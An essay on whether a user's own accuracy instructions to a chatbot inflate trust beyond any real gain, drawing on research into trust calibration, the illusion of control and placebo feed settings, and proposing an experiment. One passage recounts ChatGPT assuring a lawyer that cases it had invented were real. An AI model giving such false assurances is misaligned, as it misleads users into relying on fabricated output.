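# How writing instructions for an AI affects trust in its outputs

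## The claim and what would count as a test

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Users can tell it what they want to know and also how to write the answer, for example in two sentences, in plain English, or without anything made up. A writing instruction like this can change both the model's output and what the user believes about it, but the two changes may not be the same size.

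A user who is moving abroad asks a chatbot about visa deadlines. For the first few days she checks each answer against the embassy's website, and twice she finds a wrong date. She then adds the instruction "be accurate and say if you are unsure". The next replies read well and none carries a warning, so she stops checking. She can't tell from the replies whether the model now makes fewer mistakes, or whether it makes as many as before and she no longer catches them.

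The claim, still an open hypothesis, is that writing an instruction like hers increases people's trust in the answers more than it improves the answers. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025), a survey of 60 papers, makes a similar point. It warns that designers often ask people to configure a model before they understand how it behaves, and that this may lead to overtrust, but the warning is not based on measurement. Two older ideas from psychology would predict the same effect as the claim. The illusion of control is people's belief that their actions influence an outcome when they don't, or influence it more than they do. Expectancy effects are shifts in a person's judgement caused by what she expects from a system.

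An accuracy instruction is a request that the model be correct, avoid making things up or admit when it does not know. A pushback instruction is a request that it criticise, disagree or point out errors. Either is a standing instruction if the user saves it for all later conversations. SlashGear's *You Can Stop ChatGPT (And Other AI Chatbots) From Glazing* recommends saving a standing instruction against flattery ("glazing" in slang) in the custom instructions field of a chatbot's settings.

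### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most work on trust in machines goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on studies of pilots, ship crews and plant operators. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. Reliance is the behavior that can follow from trust. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because she has no time to engage it. A tired user may also rely on an answer she half doubts because checking it would take ten minutes. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which examines how readers judge research summaries, still uses this definition and distinguishes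 trust from both reliance and trustworthiness, the actual quality of the system.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) takes the same position on chatbots. It treats overreliance as an act, such as accepting a wrong answer or handing over a decision that the user should have kept. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself.

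Calibration is how well trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. One of their examples of misplaced trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions rather than the whole system. In the visa case, the user may overestimate the model in general, fail to notice whether her instruction made any difference, or trust its legal advice because she trusts its dates.

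Lee and See also suggest why an instruction might raise trust, although they wrote long before today's chatbots. People base trust on a machine's performance (how well it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for), and they infer one from another. Someone who writes "be accurate" learns nothing new about the AI's performance, but she has given it a purpose and may infer its performance from that.

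*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots. Some of the middle-school pupils built ones that gave wrong answers on purpose. One of these pupils had built two bots, one of them designed to give wrong answers, and called both trustworthy because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". A few remarks from children do not establish how adults reason, but they suggest that a person who rates a chatbot as trustworthy may mean that it follows its instructions. For a test of the claim, it is safer to define trust more narrowly, as the user's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers can compare that estimate with the actual share of correct answers.

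### What a user can see of compliance

Compliance means that the model does what the user asked, judged by measurement rather than by appearance. How much compliance a user can observe depends on the request.

Users can easily tell whether a model has followed a request for a shorter or simpler answer. A user can count the sentences, and if a word puzzles her, she knows the answer was not simple enough. The interview guide for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offered participants several such follow-up prompts, including "Provide a shorter explanation" and "Explain like I'm five". A user's trust that the model will follow these requests is unlikely to be far off, because she can adjust it after each reply.

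The same guide included "Explain why your answer may be wrong". A model can respond to that request with the tone of criticism but no useful criticism. For example, a model asked to be harsh about a business plan may open with "this has serious problems" and then fault the headings while missing an arithmetic error in the revenue forecast. The person who wrote the plan can see that the response is harsh, but she can judge whether it criticizes the right things only as far as she already understands the plan's weaknesses, and she presumably asked because she doesn't fully understand them.

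An accuracy instruction gives her even less to go on. A correct date and an incorrect one look alike, so she has to check them against a source outside the conversation. Asking the model again only produces another claim to check. In a New York case that became notorious in 2023, lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes smartphone screenshots in which one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one case, Varghese, was real and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the legal databases LexisNexis and Westlaw (Mind Matters, 2023).

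Telling an AI "Say if you are unsure" does not necessarily escape the difficulty, because any warning it gives, though visible, can be a matter of style. Ozturk and colleagues built a platform where a slider marked "confidence" made the chatbot hedge or assert, while a separate bar showed the model's confidence in the particular answer, from 0 to 100. They kept the two apart so that pupils could notice how loosely the two were connected.

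The absence of a warning is even harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it attaches a warning to half of its 20 wrong answers and to none of the right ones, then 80 of the 90 unmarked answers are correct, or 89%. If it does not follow the request and marks nothing, the figure is 80%. A user who asks three questions will probably see no warning in either case. She may still take the lack of warnings to mean that the model looked for doubts and found none.

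### Measuring trust inflation

Let *a* be the actual accuracy of the answers and *b* the accuracy that the user believes they have. (Where the model may give warnings, both should refer to the answers that arrive without one.) A subscript 0 means without the instruction and 1 means with it. Then

trust inflation = (b₁ − b₀) − (a₁ − a₀)

that is, the rise in believed accuracy minus the rise in actual accuracy.

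Suppose that without the instruction the model is right 80% of the time and the user believes it is right 85% of the time, so a₀ = 0.80 and b₀ = 0.85. With the instruction, accuracy rises to a₁ = 0.82 and belief to b₁ = 0.93, so inflation is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The user's total overtrust is now 0.93 − 0.82 = 0.11, but 0.05 of that was there before she wrote the instruction. Researchers who measured only people who already use such instructions would find the 0.11 and might attribute all of it to the instruction.

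Inflation is also not always harmful. A suspicious user who starts at 0.60 and moves to 0.70 has an inflation of 0.08, more than in the first example, but she ends up closer to the truth. The harm depends on where the user started and what she does next. Suppose the first user used to check half of the answers and caught every error in the answers she checked. Out of 100 answers, 20 were wrong and she missed 10 of them. With the instruction, only 18 are wrong, but she no longer checks any answers, so she misses all 18.

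How much should a reasonable user expect from an instruction? Write *c* for the chance that the model complies and a_C for its accuracy when it does. If an ignored instruction leaves accuracy where it was, she should expect

c × a_C + (1 − c) × a₀

With c = 0.5 and a_C = 0.84, this comes to 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82, the figure in the example. A user who treats the instruction as a guarantee sets both c and a_C to 1, and so expects no errors. Overestimating c and overestimating a_C are separate mistakes. A user who is certain the model will comply, but is right about the effect of compliance, expects 0.84, a gain of only 0.04. The user in the example expected a gain of 0.08, so even if she was certain of compliance, she must have thought it at least twice as effective as it was. Telling her that models often ignore instructions would correct only part of her error.

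### A strong and a weak reading

The claim can mean two things. On the strong reading, writing instructions raises trust by the same amount whether or not the model follows them. On the weak reading, trust does fall when the model ignores an instruction, but by less than accuracy does. In Lee and See's terms, trust has poor resolution on the weak reading and no resolution on the strong one.

The strong reading, even if true, would not show that users are making an error. A sensible user who cannot observe whether the model complies will also raise her trust equally in both cases, because she cannot tell them apart. Whether she is in error depends on how much her trust rises. The table continues the invented example, with a model that complies half the time and users who all start from a belief of 0.85.

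| | Model complies | Model ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Belief of a user who sees compliance and adjusts correctly | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Belief of a reasonable user who cannot see compliance | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Belief on the weak reading, with inflation | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Belief on the strong reading, with inflation | 0.93 | 0.93 |

An experiment therefore has to establish how much belief changes and whether it changes differently when the model follows the instruction. Everyday experience is a poor guide to the second question. To distinguish an accuracy of 0.84 from one of 0.80 by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a user would have to check about 1,440 answers with the instruction and as many without it, which no one does for questions like visa deadlines.

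### The experiment the claim needs

Participants would ask a chatbot factual questions and have sources they could check. After a first round without instructions, the researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. Participants in the first group would write an accuracy instruction. Those in the second would each receive an instruction written by someone in the first, so that only the authorship differed. The third group would have no instruction. Without telling participants, the researchers would have the chatbot apply an accuracy instruction for only half of each group. For that half of the third group, they would use an instruction written by someone else.

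Random assignment matters because people who choose to write such instructions are unlikely to be typical. They may have caught more errors and been warier to begin with. Writing instructions might also lower trust by reminding the writer that the model makes mistakes, so the design must be able to detect a decrease.

If people who write an instruction trust the answers more than people who are given one, authorship has an effect of its own. If people who are given an instruction trust the answers more than people who have none, the mere presence of an instruction is enough to raise trust. This second comparison is confounded, because an accuracy instruction may make answers longer or more careful in manner, and people respond to manner. In research by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues, summarised by UC Irvine (2025), participants had more confidence in longer explanations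 even when the added length did not improve accuracy. A group that sees the altered answers without knowing of any instruction would show how much of the rise in trust comes only from how the answers read.

To measure belief, researchers should ask participants a question with a right answer, such as "how many of the next 20 replies will be correct?". They should ask it before the instruction, immediately after it, and again after participants have seen some replies. The second measurement captures the effect of writing before any new evidence arrives. Participants should also estimate how likely the model is to comply. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether participants misjudged c or a_C.

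Checking has to be measured separately. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting how often users click on sources, planting errors to see who catches them, and recording the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people drop their own first answer for the machine's. They also list "weight of advice", a measure of how far someone shifts a numerical estimate towards the machine's. Source clicks and planted errors fit this claim best, because the visa user's problem is that she stopped checking.

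The hardest part is controlling whether the model follows the instruction. Even when it does, a real gain of a few percentage points would be too small for participants to notice. The researchers would do better to prepare answers with known error rates, say 10% when the model supposedly applies the instruction and 30% when it does not. A participant who checked 20 answers would then find about two errors in the first case and about six in the second.

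Ozturk and colleagues show that such a manipulation can be hidden from users. Their platform sometimes rewrote a chatbot's reply into a fluent but false one, and the interface gave no sign of it. The platform inserted more errors when a pupil's instructions to the chatbot were vague. This suits a lesson on careful design, but a test of trust would have to assign the errors at random.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for the overall plan. It tested whether users judge a language model by what it does or by what they have heard about it, and varied the two independently. Each of 162 participants read a description of a weak, middling or strong model and then worked with a weak, middling or strong one. The experiment covered every combination, in two model families. A test of the present claim needs the same design, but with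 a user's instruction in place of the description and the model's compliance in place of its capability.

Other parts of the study by Morabito and colleagues would have to change. They asked participants how useful, easy to use and intelligent the model seemed, not how often it was right, and their tasks (recreating an image, drafting a message, inventing acronyms) gave people few facts to check. Nine participants in each of the 18 combinations may also be too few to support the strong reading. That reading predicts no difference between two groups, and a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. No published experiment appears to have varied both a user's own accuracy instruction and the model's compliance with it in this way.

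## Lottery tickets and the illusion of control

The illusion of control became famous through an office lottery, which the psychologist Ellen Langer reported in 1975 as one of six studies of games of chance. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the design. An experimenter sold 53 office workers $1 tickets, each a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matching one that a chooser had picked. The winner would take the $53 collected. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked everyone how much they would sell their ticket for. The people who had picked their own card asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

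Every ticket had a 1 in 53 chance of winning $53, so it was worth $1 no matter who had picked it. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, took the choosers' higher price as a sign that they felt more likely to win. She defined the illusion as expecting a "personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". In her view, people confuse chance with skill. A shopper who picks her own tomatoes gets better ones than the stallholder would pick for her, and people expect choosing to help in a lottery too when it resembles a task of skill.

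Langer named four such resemblances: choice, competition, familiarity and involvement. To test involvement, she had some lottery players learn their three numbers over several days while others learned all three at once. The first group was more confident of winning. When offered a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds, 64% of the first group kept their old ticket, compared with 32% of the second. If writing an instruction works like picking a ticket or following its numbers, the visa user would trust the answers more because the instruction is her own.

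### What the resale price measured

Taken literally, a price of $8.67 implies that choosers believed they had a 16% chance of winning, when the real chance was under 2%. Few of them can have believed that, and even the people who had not chosen their card asked for nearly twice what they had paid. Choosers may have liked the player on their card, or dreaded selling it and then seeing it win.

Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, gave numbered tickets to 61 engineering students and offered each a chocolate truffle for swapping with a classmate. Thirty-six refused. When asked directly about the odds, only 5 of them thought their own ticket was more likely to win than any other, while 4 thought it was less likely and 27 saw no difference. Over 90% of students agreed to swap when they had pens instead of tickets.

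Bar-Hillel and Neter attributed people's reluctance to swap lottery tickets to anticipated regret, but their attempts to vary the regret did not work as they expected. In one experiment, 74% of students swapped when the whole class would learn whether they had given up the winning ticket, but only 43% swapped when the ticket they gave up was removed from the draw and so could not win. The reason for the reluctance is still unsettled, but an inflated estimate of the odds explains little of it. Researchers could similarly mistake a user's attachment to a chatbot she has customised for a belief that the chatbot is accurate.

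Langer's result has also been hard to repeat. Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber tried to replicate it in four experiments and reported in 1995 that none succeeded. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes their report. Clark and Wohl write that Robert Ladouceur's laboratory in Quebec had similar trouble when it looked for the effect in coin tosses and dice.

### Seventeen experiments on choice

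*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the largest test of the effect, with 17 experiments and 10,825 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance and say they had expected the effect to be robust.

In Studies 1 to 7, participants either chose their lottery numbers or received them at random. One of these studies used colours on a roulette wheel instead. Some participants then rated their chances, and others bet up to 50 cents of real money. The researchers varied whether people chose before or after the computer had drawn the winner, and in some studies they made the odds hard to work out or left them unstated. In Studies 8 and 9, people chose among chocolates that looked identical. In these nine studies, people who chose were no more confident than the others, bet no more, and neither expected nor got more pleasure from their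 chocolate.

Study 10 tested whether the measures were too insensitive to detect an effect. For half the participants, each of six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, so choosing gave no advantage. For the other half, the chances ranged from 10% for number 1 to 60% for number 6, so participants who could choose could pick the best number. Choice raised bets only in the second group. The table gives the main comparisons. In it, *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small.

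| Study | Measure | Chose | Received at random | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Felt likelihood of winning (1 to 9) | 5.49 | 5.45 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.21 | $0.21 | 0.00 |
| 10, equal odds | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10, unequal odds | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 | 0.31 |
| 12, two boxes | Estimated chance that own box wins | 50.9% | 49.0% | 0.16 |
| 13, three boxes | Same | 35.6% | 32.1% | 0.29 |
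| 14, four boxes | Same | 28.1% | 25.7% | 0.18 |
| 15, three boxes, equal odds stated | Same | 35.7% | 33.7% | 0.19 |

In Study 10, bets responded to real control, but only weakly. A chooser who took number 6 had a 60% chance of winning, against an average of 35% for people with random numbers. This 25-point advantage raised bets by 5 cents. If bets rise in proportion to the perceived chance of winning, an illusion of control worth 3 percentage points would raise them by less than a cent. That is a *d* of about 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 400 people. The null results for betting therefore rule out a large illusion of control but not a small one.

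A small difference did appear when participants had to state probabilities. In Studies 12 to 15, they saw identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, and estimated the chance that theirs was the winner. Participants who chose their box gave estimates 2 to 3.5 percentage points higher than those who did not. This gap came from a minority, since between 76% and 85% of participants in each study gave their box's exact chance of winning.

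### A belief that was there before the choice

Klusowski and colleagues argue that choosing need not have changed anyone's mind in that minority. Suppose 100 people face three boxes. Eighty believe that each box has a one-in-three chance. The other twenty believe, whatever the experimenter tells them, that the middle box has a 50% chance and the outer two have 25% each. If everyone chooses, the twenty take the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is

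0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%

If the computer hands out the boxes at random, only a third of the twenty get the middle one, and the average is

0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × (50% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 33.3%

Choosers look more confident by 3.3 points, about the gap in Study 13, although everyone believes what they believed at the start.

The researchers tested whether choosing a box makes people more optimistic about it or only reveals which box they already favored. They looked at each person's estimate for the box they rated highest, whether or not it was their own. In the example, this estimate averages 36.7% in both groups. If choosing made people optimistic, the average would be higher among those who had chosen, but it was not higher in Studies 12 to 15.

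Studies 16 and 17 repeated the comparison as a planned test and added a third group, who gave their estimates before they had a box. In Study 16, the top estimate averaged 39.9% in that group, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after receiving a box at random. The figures in Study 17 were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%. Choosers had the lowest average both times. But the gap that the selection argument is meant to explain had almost disappeared in these studies. Choosers rated their own box only 1.0 and 0.4 points higher than the others did, and neither difference was statistically significant. The two studies are good evidence that choice did not create a belief, but weaker evidence that selection accounts for the gap in the earlier studies.

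*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated Study 17 with 3,064 people and stricter attention checks. The share of participants who gave the three boxes unequal chances was 20.7% among those who had no box yet, 22.0% among those who had chosen one and 22.2% among those who had been randomly given one. In the comparison between choosing and random allocation, the data were 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference than if it did. In the comparison between choosing and having no box yet, they were 22 times more likely. Unequal estimates were more common among people who agreed with superstitious statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny", and among gamblers with more severe gambling problems.

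The standard meta-analysis of the illusion of control, by Presson and Benassi, was published in 1996, so it includes none of this work. Clark and Wohl, who wrote after Klusowski and colleagues but before the replication, accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but suspect that the new experiments attack a straw man. Lottery players who pick family birthdays already think those numbers are special, and Clark and Wohl see choice as only one of many things that can encourage the belief that a game involves more than chance.

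### The control heuristic

Thompson and colleagues (1998), in *Illusions of control, underestimations, and accuracy*, propose that people estimate their control with a rule of thumb, the control heuristic. This explanation does not depend on choice. Thompson's shorter paper *Illusions of Control* describes the heuristic's two components as intentionality, whether a person meant to bring the outcome about, and connection to the outcome, whether she can see a link between her action and the outcome. If both hold, she infers that she was in control. Someone who presses a switch because she wants light, and sees the lamp come on, is right to infer this. The rule fails when the outcome would have happened anyway, because it leaves out what happens without the action.

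An instruction to be accurate, followed by a plausible answer, could supply both components. The visa user wants a correct date, asks for accuracy, and a moment later reads a date that looks correct. This is an inference from the theory, which predates chatbots. The same inference would apply to a slider that changes nothing, as long as a good result follows when someone moves it.

Three further findings suggest when the inference would be strongest. The first is that people report more control when the outcome they want occurs more often. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* describes a task in which people press one of two keys to make a happy face appear. If the face appears 75% of the time whichever key they press, they report some control, but at 25% they report little or none. A model that is right 80% of the time without any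 instruction resembles the 75% case.

The illusion of control may also depend on how often people act. Participants asked to work out whether a button has any effect often answer accurately, whereas those asked to make the outcome happen often overestimate their control. Helena Matute's *Illusion of Control* (1996) tested whether this is because the two groups press the button at different rates. Someone who presses at every opportunity never learns what happens when she doesn't. Someone who writes a standing instruction for an AI is in the same position, because the instruction is always on.

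The order of successes may matter as well. In *Heads I win, tails it's chance* (1975), Langer and Jane Roth had people guess coin tosses and rigged the feedback. Those whose correct guesses came early thought themselves better at guessing. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two attempts to repeat this, one successful and one with mixed results. The successful one, *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023), found a smaller effect than its authors had expected.

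Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, object that Langer and Roth asked about successes and never about control. They had 334 people bet on 48 computerised free kicks, always with 8 goals, and varied only when the goals came. Participants felt most in control through their own skill when goals became more frequent towards the end, the reverse of the older finding. The visa user's experience fits this pattern, since all the errors she noticed came before she wrote her instruction.

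People can also feel more in control when a result matches their action. In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding and Feeling of Control Judgments* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018), people pressed an arrow key and then saw an arrow that pointed, at random, the same way or a different way. The match and the number of keys they could choose from each affected how much control they felt. When a user tells a model to push back and it replies in a harsh tone, the result matches the instruction in a similar way. But the user could feel in control without believing the model's criticism is right, and Barlas and Kopp did not measure any comparable belief.

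### From tickets to instructions

Wohl and Enzle's *The Deployment of Personal Luck* divides Langer's illusion into two errors: believing that a chance event is controllable, and believing that one has the ability to control it. The first is usually not an error for a user who writes instructions to a chatbot, because models do follow many requests and an accuracy instruction may bring a real improvement. The user can still be wrong about the size of that improvement. Study 10 is the better comparison. In it, people raised their bets when choosing gave them an advantage and kept them the same when it did not, but they knew the odds, whereas a chatbot user isn't told how many errors her instruction will prevent.

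The null results count most against one version of the claim, that people trust an instruction more because they wrote it. Trust inflation can occur without this effect. A user may have believed for years that computers do what people tell them, and so expect a large gain from any accuracy instruction, her own or a stranger's. Her trust then rises by more than accuracy does, even though writing the instruction changed none of her beliefs about instructions. Similarly, the twenty people who favour the middle box overestimate their chances whenever they hold it, even if the computer gave it to them.

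The selection argument also exposes a weakness in experiments that compare people who write an instruction with people who receive someone else's. Each writer will use the wording she thinks will work best, while a recipient may prefer a different wording and expect less from the one she is given. Writers would then report more trust than recipients for the same reason that choosers reported better odds. To detect this, researchers could have everyone rate several wordings before writing or receiving one, as the third group in Studies 16 and 17 rated the boxes.

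Using a chatbot gives people more opportunity to develop an illusion of control than the lottery experiments did. Participants in those experiments chose a box once, with a single click. Klusowski and colleagues did not test involvement, competition or familiarity, and Monson and colleagues say that longer or more engaging tasks might give a different result. Writing an instruction, reading the replies and revising the wording is closer to Langer's involvement study than to her choice study. This similarity is a reason to test whether involvement has an effect with chatbots, but it is hardly evidence that it does.

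People underestimate their control as well as overestimate it, writes Don Moore, who studies overconfidence, in *Illusions of Control*. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) suggests that imperfect information may explain the findings better than bias does. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and a user has no idea how many of them her instruction will prevent. She might reasonably guess half, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the true gain is 2 points, she overestimates the instruction's effect by 8, and if it is 15, she underestimates it by 5. The same guess can therefore lead her to trust one model too much and another too little, even though she has no special faith in her own actions.

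Imperfect information and the control heuristic lead to different predictions about repeated use. A user who merely lacks information should correct her estimate of the instruction's effect if she sees checked answers both with and without it. If she relies on the control heuristic, her estimate depends on how often a good answer follows the instruction. She should then give an instruction that does nothing more credit when the model is right 95% of the time than when it is right 60% of the time. Users who never turn the instruction off should give it the most credit.

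## Controls that do little

Unlike lottery players, who can't influence the draw, people who use software usually have some control over it, but they often can't tell how much. Some buttons at pedestrian crossings do nothing. Social media sites offer settings such as "not interested in this post" but seldom document what they change. An instruction to a chatbot may likewise do a lot, a little or nothing, and its author has no easy way to find out which.

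Research on weak or fake controls has measured people's satisfaction and what they rely on. In one set of experiments, people browsed a news feed with a slider that did not work as labeled. In another, people decided whether to use a formula's forecasts, and some could change them slightly.

### A slider that shuffled the feed

In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) built an experimental social media feed and studied, through interviews and an online experiment, how people used its controls. Some controls worked and others changed the feed at random. Viewers were more satisfied with feeds that had a control, whether or not it worked. On people's ordinary social media feeds, the existing controls made little difference to satisfaction, and people often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly to reach what they wanted.

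A fake slider might please people for several reasons, and not all of them involve a false belief. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested four explanations against each other. They recruited a random sample of American adults and had 762 of them browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds under one of five conditions:

- a feed in chronological order with no setting (66 people)
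- a shuffled feed with no setting (66)
- a chronological feed with a working popularity slider (254)
- a chronological feed with a fake popularity slider (226)
- a chronological feed with a button that swapped the first two threads (150)

The working slider sorted the threads by number of likes and divided them into seven equal groups, one for each position. The fake slider shuffled the threads and then divided them into seven groups. Both sliders left the feed in its original order until the participant used them. The table lists the four explanations and what happened to each.

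| Explanation | Prediction | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: people believe the slider improves the feed | Those who use a slider, even a fake one, feel more in control and therefore more satisfied | Supported, but the effect was small |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | Those who click are more satisfied without feeling more in control, even if they only swap two threads | Not supported |
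| Having the option: people value a control they could use | Those who have a slider are more satisfied even if they never touch it | Not supported |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied | A shuffled feed with no setting satisfies people more than a chronological one | Not supported |

The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two conditions was 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no setting. There was a 96% probability that the true difference was below 0.45. The estimated effect of the fake slider was therefore no more than 0.13 points. In 2018, a fake slider had added about 1 point compared with no slider, according to a figure supplied by Vaccaro, who worked on both studies.

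Only 32% of people with the working slider used it, and only 28% of those with the fake one did. Among those who used the fake slider, the estimated probability of feeling in control, defined as scoring at least 6 out of 8 on two questions, rose from 8% to 12%. The fake slider multiplied this probability by about 1.5 and the working slider by about 1.3, but both estimates were so uncertain that the difference means little. People who felt more in control also tended to be more satisfied.

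The evidence for the expectation account is indirect. Participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who used it may have differed from the rest. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for some differences, such as how much control people generally feel they have over their lives, but could not adjust for everything. They also chose not to ask participants what they expected of the slider, because asking can strengthen expectations.

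This design would provide much of the experiment needed to test the claim if an accuracy instruction replaced the slider and believed accuracy replaced satisfaction. The change of measure matters because someone who believes that 93% of a chatbot's answers are correct can be wrong by a definite amount, while someone who enjoys a shuffled feed can be wrong about why she enjoys it but not about whether she does.

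The slider was also easier to check than an accuracy instruction. Every post displayed its number of likes, so a suspicious participant could move the slider to the most popular setting and see whether the numbers went up. The visa user has no similar way to check. A fake accuracy instruction might therefore deceive people more easily than the fake slider did, but that is a guess.

### Why the later estimate was smaller

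Low use is an obvious possible explanation. If 30% of people use a slider and the others gain nothing from it, users must gain more than 3 points on average to raise the overall average by 1 point. The slider in the 2018 study filtered the feed from the start, so it affected even people who never touched it. The participants also differed. In the main 2025 experiment, few people were willing to use their own Twitter accounts, and the researchers analysed those few separately. Everyone else saw posts on topics they had picked from a list. Of this group, about 90% saw posts from a single pool that no longer updated because a server failed early in the study.

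Hsu and colleagues therefore ran follow-up experiments with people who used Twitter at least once a month and who browsed their own feeds. Including the Twitter users from the main experiment, they had 123 people and 177 browsing sessions. Some participants browsed with no slider, the working slider and the fake slider in turn, because the 2018 study had also compared conditions within each person. Others had a vaguer slider, labelled only "Popularity", that was always on.

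In the follow-up, between 60% and 67% of people with a slider used it, about twice the share in the main experiment. Average satisfaction was still the same with the working slider as without any setting, and the plausible gain was at most 0.43 points. The order of the conditions also made little difference. Low use and the choice of participants therefore do not seem to explain why the 2018 effect was so much larger, although the follow-up was small and its estimates are less certain than the main experiment's.

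The fake slider of 2018 may have been useful, though Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time. People with the slider could move it to see different posts, even if those were no more popular, while people without it saw only the first ten. In the 2025 feed, anyone could see more posts by scrolling down.

The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a user asks for accuracy and the model gives longer answers with as many errors as before. If the extra detail helps her, she has good reason to be more satisfied, and a researcher who measured only satisfaction would wrongly count the increase as a placebo effect.

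In the follow-up, participants who had a slider but left it alone reported feeling more in control than participants without one, yet they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these participants may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used the slider meant that they had changed it. A chatbot user could also feel in control because a settings page exists, or because she believes her instruction is working. Only the second feeling implies anything about the accuracy of the answers, so a questionnaire should ask about the two separately.

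### Taking the blame when a control fails

Vaccaro and colleagues report that when the feed didn't match their expectations, users in the 2018 study often took responsibility themselves instead of concluding that the control was broken. They did this both with controls that worked and with controls that operated at random. Hsu and colleagues add that participants easily found ways to explain how unexpected posts still fitted the purpose of the setting.

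A habit of blaming the wording of an instruction for errors would protect trust from the evidence that should lower it. Suppose the visa user catches a wrong date after writing "be accurate and say if you are unsure". She might decide that such instructions don't work and go back to checking. Or she might decide that she should have written "use only official sources" and change the wording. She can then blame the error on the old instruction and trust the new one as much as she first trusted the old one. If the new wording also fails, she can repeat the process, and no number of errors needs to change her opinion of instructions in general.

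Users are sometimes right to blame themselves, however. A user who asked for visa rules without giving her nationality partly caused the problem, and a better request would help. Some participants in the 2018 study may likewise have misused a control that worked. But users are wrong to blame their wording for errors the model would have made under any wording.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Participants would write an instruction about accuracy for a chatbot, and the researchers would then plant an error in its answers. Half the participants could then rewrite their instruction, and everyone would estimate how many of the next 20 answers will be correct. If the estimates recover among those who rewrite, even though the error rate stays the same, self-blame is keeping trust up. Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure anything like this, and their study predates today's chatbots.

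A control can mislead people even when it works. In earlier research that Hsu and colleagues cite, some Facebook users believed that opting out of personalised ads also stopped the company from tracking them online, when it only changed the ads. Similarly, a user whose instruction reduces invented references may assume that it has also improved the model's arithmetic.

Such beliefs matter most when they change what people do. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), cited by Hsu and colleagues, found that people with finer control over sharing their information shared more of it. The feed experiments can't show whether a weak control affects behavior in a similar way, because participants only browsed and gave ratings.

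### Small changes to a forecast

In the forecasting experiments, people chose what to rely on, and their pay depended on the choice. People often abandon a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. This is known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could alter its results.

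In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised mathematics test. They had nine pieces of information about each student. They could also use a statistical model, and the researchers told them truthfully that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $5.

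Before they began, most participants had to choose between their own estimates and the model's. In the group that could not change the model's estimates, only 32% chose the model. In the group that could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a third group, which could overrule the model completely but for only 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it. A fourth group did not have to choose, because they saw all the model's estimates and could use them as they liked.

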